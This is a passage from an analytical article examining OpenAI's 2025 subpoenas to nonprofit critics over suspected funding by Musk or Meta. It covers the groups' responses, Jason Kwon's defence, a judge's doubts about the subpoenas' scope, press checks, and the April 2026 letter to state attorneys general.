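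OpenAI's support for the policy itself was public. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced that they were dropping their competing ballot measures and backing a single one on chatbot safety for children, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The FPPC's list also shows OpenAI as the only top contributor to a measure on AI companion chatbots, with $10 million, so an organiser who looked up that measure could have found the company's name in minutes.

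If the organisers' account is right, the coalition that approached them presented itself as independent while a company with a commercial interest funded and ran it. That is closer to the definition of a front group than anything yet documented about CANI. The account has no bearing on who funded CANI, but it does make OpenAI a weaker advocate for the openness that O'Leary had demanded of its critics. California's campaign rules worked better than either side's voluntary disclosure because they put OpenAI's $10 million on a public list and would have done the same for any donor who gave a comparable sum to CANI's initiative committee.

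## The same suspicion applied to other critics, and how it was judged

OpenAI soon extended its suspicion of CANI to other critics. On 15 May 2025, two weeks after Politico reported on O'Leary's letter to CANI, she and another outside lawyer, William Savitt, wrote to Attorney General Bonta about the foundations and unions that had petitioned him. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) argued that the company's "most powerful detractors", many of whom would "massively profit if OpenAI falters", had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial reasons. Musk was the only detractor it named in that passage.

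O'Leary and Savitt treated the petitioners as civic leaders who had misread the plan, and said they hoped to keep talking to them. They did not claim that anyone had paid the petitioners, and linked them to Musk only through their arguments, some of which he was also making in court.

Musk's side encouraged the association between him and OpenAI's other critics. After Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April, Musk's lawyer pointed out that labour and charitable groups and former OpenAI employees had joined Musk in calling for a halt, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity. This gave OpenAI's lawyers some reason to ask whether the alliance went beyond shared opinions, though a litigant can claim allies without having paid or even spoken to them.

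### What OpenAI demanded

By late October 2025, at least six groups besides CANI had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI, by Field's count. They were:

- Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees;
- the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee;
- Ekō, a campaign group;
- the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI;
- the San Francisco Foundation, one of the petitioners to Bonta;
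- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The subpoena to Encode, whose requests Kwon published, mixed questions about Musk with much broader ones.

| Request | What OpenAI asked Encode for | Limited to Musk or Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Records of any Musk role in its founding, advocacy, communications or funding | Mostly; two also cover Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
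| 5 | Every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53, a California AI safety bill | No |
| 8 | Records of any Musk role in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Records of the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No, but centred on Musk's bid |

The questions about Musk had a plausible legal basis, because OpenAI's counterclaims accused him of harassing the company. Even thezvi, who is hostile to OpenAI, did not fault the request about donations from Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups. He accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of Musk's alleged harassment from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these requests were broad and poorly founded.

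OpenAI also had some reason to ask about Meta. In a court filing that August, it said Musk had tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid, Varghese reported for Reuters, although Zuckerberg had not joined. Meta had stated its own objection to the restructuring in its December 2024 letter to Bonta, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began making money, according to The Markup.

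Requests five, six and seven are harder to defend. OpenAI has its own governance records, so the sixth would mainly have shown it what its critics knew and whom they had talked to. The seventh demanded everything about the bill, with Musk as only one example. OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, an older safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

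Johnston's subpoena asked about OpenAI's governance and investment in the company, but not about SB 53. He said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report that drew on confidential conversations with former staff, so complying could have revealed those sources to OpenAI.

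### How the groups answered

Encode had the most visible connection to Musk's case because it had filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, supporting some of his arguments. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI had "not said anything since".

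The brief showed that Encode agreed with Musk on a legal question, which is weak evidence that he paid for it. According to Page, the question was whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. He noted that Delaware's attorney general, who was then negotiating with OpenAI, had also filed an amicus brief in the case.

Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". He also pointed to the Midas Project's tax return, which he said showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. The return is more useful than a denial because anyone can look it up. It makes a large secret donor in 2024 unlikely, though it can't rule one out in 2025.

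Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that its representatives had already told OpenAI, at a meeting months earlier, that they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI did not have to take their word for it, but the subpoena also asked for everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure. Bell called it "clearly a fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy.

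The Future of Life Institute is different because it had taken Musk's money. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift came before OpenAI existed and a decade before the fight over its restructuring, so it cannot have paid for opposition to that plan, but it is still reasonable to ask about later gifts. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute's president, Max Tegmark, personally in August 2025 and the institute itself on 2 October. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told Field that the subpoenas were "quite broad" and that the institute remained focused on its mission. He did not mention Musk's donations in the quoted statement.

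Field quoted no reply from Ekō or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Page wrote that both had publicly criticised Musk, as had Encode and the Midas Project. Public criticism makes secret funding from Musk somewhat less likely, though a group he funded could criticise him as cover.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two statements on X in October 2025. He argued that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his financial benefit and that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support. Kwon found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk. Since Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, he thought OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was involved. He applied the same reasoning to the other groups because they had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued. He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather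 facts and said they "don't assign fault or carry penalties".

Kwon also responded to complaints about OpenAI's methods. A sheriff's deputy had served Calvin at home as he sat down to dinner. Kwon said that OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies commonly work part-time as process servers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He said that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 without opposing it, and that a demand for "all" documents was standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. He added that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused other requests, and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

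Some of this is persuasive. Lawyers do ask for more than they expect to get, and the deputy's visit is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives if the firm's usual vendor arranged it. Broad opening demands are easier to excuse if negotiation follows, but Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection. Kwon described the lawyers' exchanges as civil, so there was some contact, but he gave no example of OpenAI narrowing a request.

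Encode's brief does not explain the other subpoenas either. Page noted that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring, and Kwon treated this as support for Musk. By that standard, almost any opponent of the plan was a suspect. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of the plan. If so, hidden payments are not needed to explain why a safety group opposed it.

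Kwon and Page also disagreed about how open Encode had been. Page said Encode's brief included funding information. Such statements usually cover who paid for the brief, but Kwon wanted to know who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. Encode could therefore have disclosed what courts normally expect without fully answering Kwon's question.

### The charge of intimidation, and a dissent inside OpenAI

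Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while California was debating SB 53. Johnston thought the company might have wanted to overwhelm small groups with paperwork in the weeks before the two attorneys general decided on the restructuring.

The subpoenas burdened the nonprofits that received them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston later approached for legal insurance turned him down, and at least one cited the OpenAI–Musk dispute. According to Al-Sibai, Calvin told the San Francisco Standard that if OpenAI's goal was to make Encode's work harder, he could not say "it didn't have any success". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might suit a fight between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed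 at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving this way, suggested that OpenAI might instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would have been more convincing if Kwon had disowned any of the requests, but he published and defended them. The damage to OpenAI's reputation has lasted. In 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas among the things that had unsettled nonprofit leaders.

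Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly in a personal capacity. He wrote, at "possibly a risk to my whole career", that Calvin's account "doesn't seem great". He accepted that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him on what was already public. His main concern was that OpenAI could lose the trust it needed if it even seemed to target "the little guy", and he recalled an earlier crisis over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company.

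Achiam did not say whether Musk or anyone else was funding the critics. His argument would hold even if OpenAI's suspicions were right, since a company can ask a fair question in a way that frightens people.

### A judge's doubts about scope

The court handling Musk's lawsuit also thought that OpenAI might be going too far. A judge had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI and his past plans for it. Field reported that in August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Calvin said that a magistrate judge, the kind who often handles pretrial disputes over evidence, had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery.

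In the words Field quoted, the judge addressed how far OpenAI could use the inquiry into Musk's bid to reach other material, and did not mention any nonprofit. OpenAI served Calvin and Johnston that same month, so the judge may have had other demands in mind. The remarks are sometimes read more broadly, as a verdict on the nonprofit subpoenas. Thezvi told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going well beyond questions about competitors.

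The judge's remarks also did not settle who had funded OpenAI's critics, because they only limited what OpenAI could ask for. The subpoenas continued, and the Future of Life Institute received one in October. By 10 October Kwon was saying that discovery had closed. His statements that month were OpenAI's fullest public defence of its suspicions, but he cited no document showing that Musk had paid any of the groups.

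### What reporters checked

Most press coverage was unfavourable to OpenAI's theory, but much of it relied on a few pieces of original reporting. Politico examined state filings and questioned CANI in May 2025, and found no definite sign of a link to Musk. The San Francisco Standard made the most concrete check that September by asking the owners of the Tesla Place house about the name. It also interviewed O'Leary and several of the people she suspected.

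The articles by Al-Sibai and The Decoder largely retold the Standard's findings, so they add little independent evidence. Goldman interviewed Calvin and one of his colleagues for Fortune, but her remark that OpenAI had offered "little evidence" comes from her summary of the Standard's article, so it is not independent confirmation. Field interviewed several subpoena recipients for The Verge and obtained firsthand denials and Johnston's income figure, but no outside audit of anyone's donors. Thezvi's judgment that links to Musk and Zuckerberg "very clearly never existed" goes further than any of this reporting supports.

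Reporters had access to people on both sides, and OpenAI had good reason to give them its best evidence. None of them reported a payment from Musk, which is some evidence that there wasn't one. Their checks were much less informative about other competitors. Answering O'Leary's question about donors with stakes in rival companies would require a list of each group's funders, and none of these outlets published one.

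### The April 2026 letter

OpenAI wrote again to attorneys general Bonta and Jennings on 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's case. The Sacramento Bee obtained the letter, which was from Kwon. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reported that the letter accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding as Musk looked for damaging information about Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the charge in an interview with Russell. The long quotations in QOSHE's *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk ‘anti-competitive behavior’ ahead of trial*, a copy of an article from The Hill, name Musk but otherwise refer only to "competitors". Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter.

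The letter cited a New Yorker article published the same day. According to a passage from the article reproduced in Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’*, intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of research on Altman. If that is right, Musk was willing to have other people work against OpenAI for him, which makes OpenAI's original suspicion of CANI a little more plausible. But circulating research on a rival executive is different from funding a nonprofit, and the passage mentions no nonprofit.

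The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker. Gizmodo described text messages from 2025 in which Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" with Musk and others. Zuckerberg suggested discussing it by phone, but by OpenAI's own account he did not join the bid.

Neither these accounts of the letter nor Varghese's mentions an allegation that Musk or Zuckerberg funded CANI or any other nonprofit critic. Kwon was asking the two officials who supervise charities to investigate Musk, so proof that he had secretly paid for a nonprofit campaign would have belonged in the letter, and reporters would probably have led with it. Its absence from the coverage is modest evidence that OpenAI still had no such proof.

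The trial did not establish who was paying OpenAI's nonprofit critics. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the argument that a person's own misconduct should count against their claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* described that defence as being about Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI employees for a rival business, so even a ruling on it would probably have left the funding question open.
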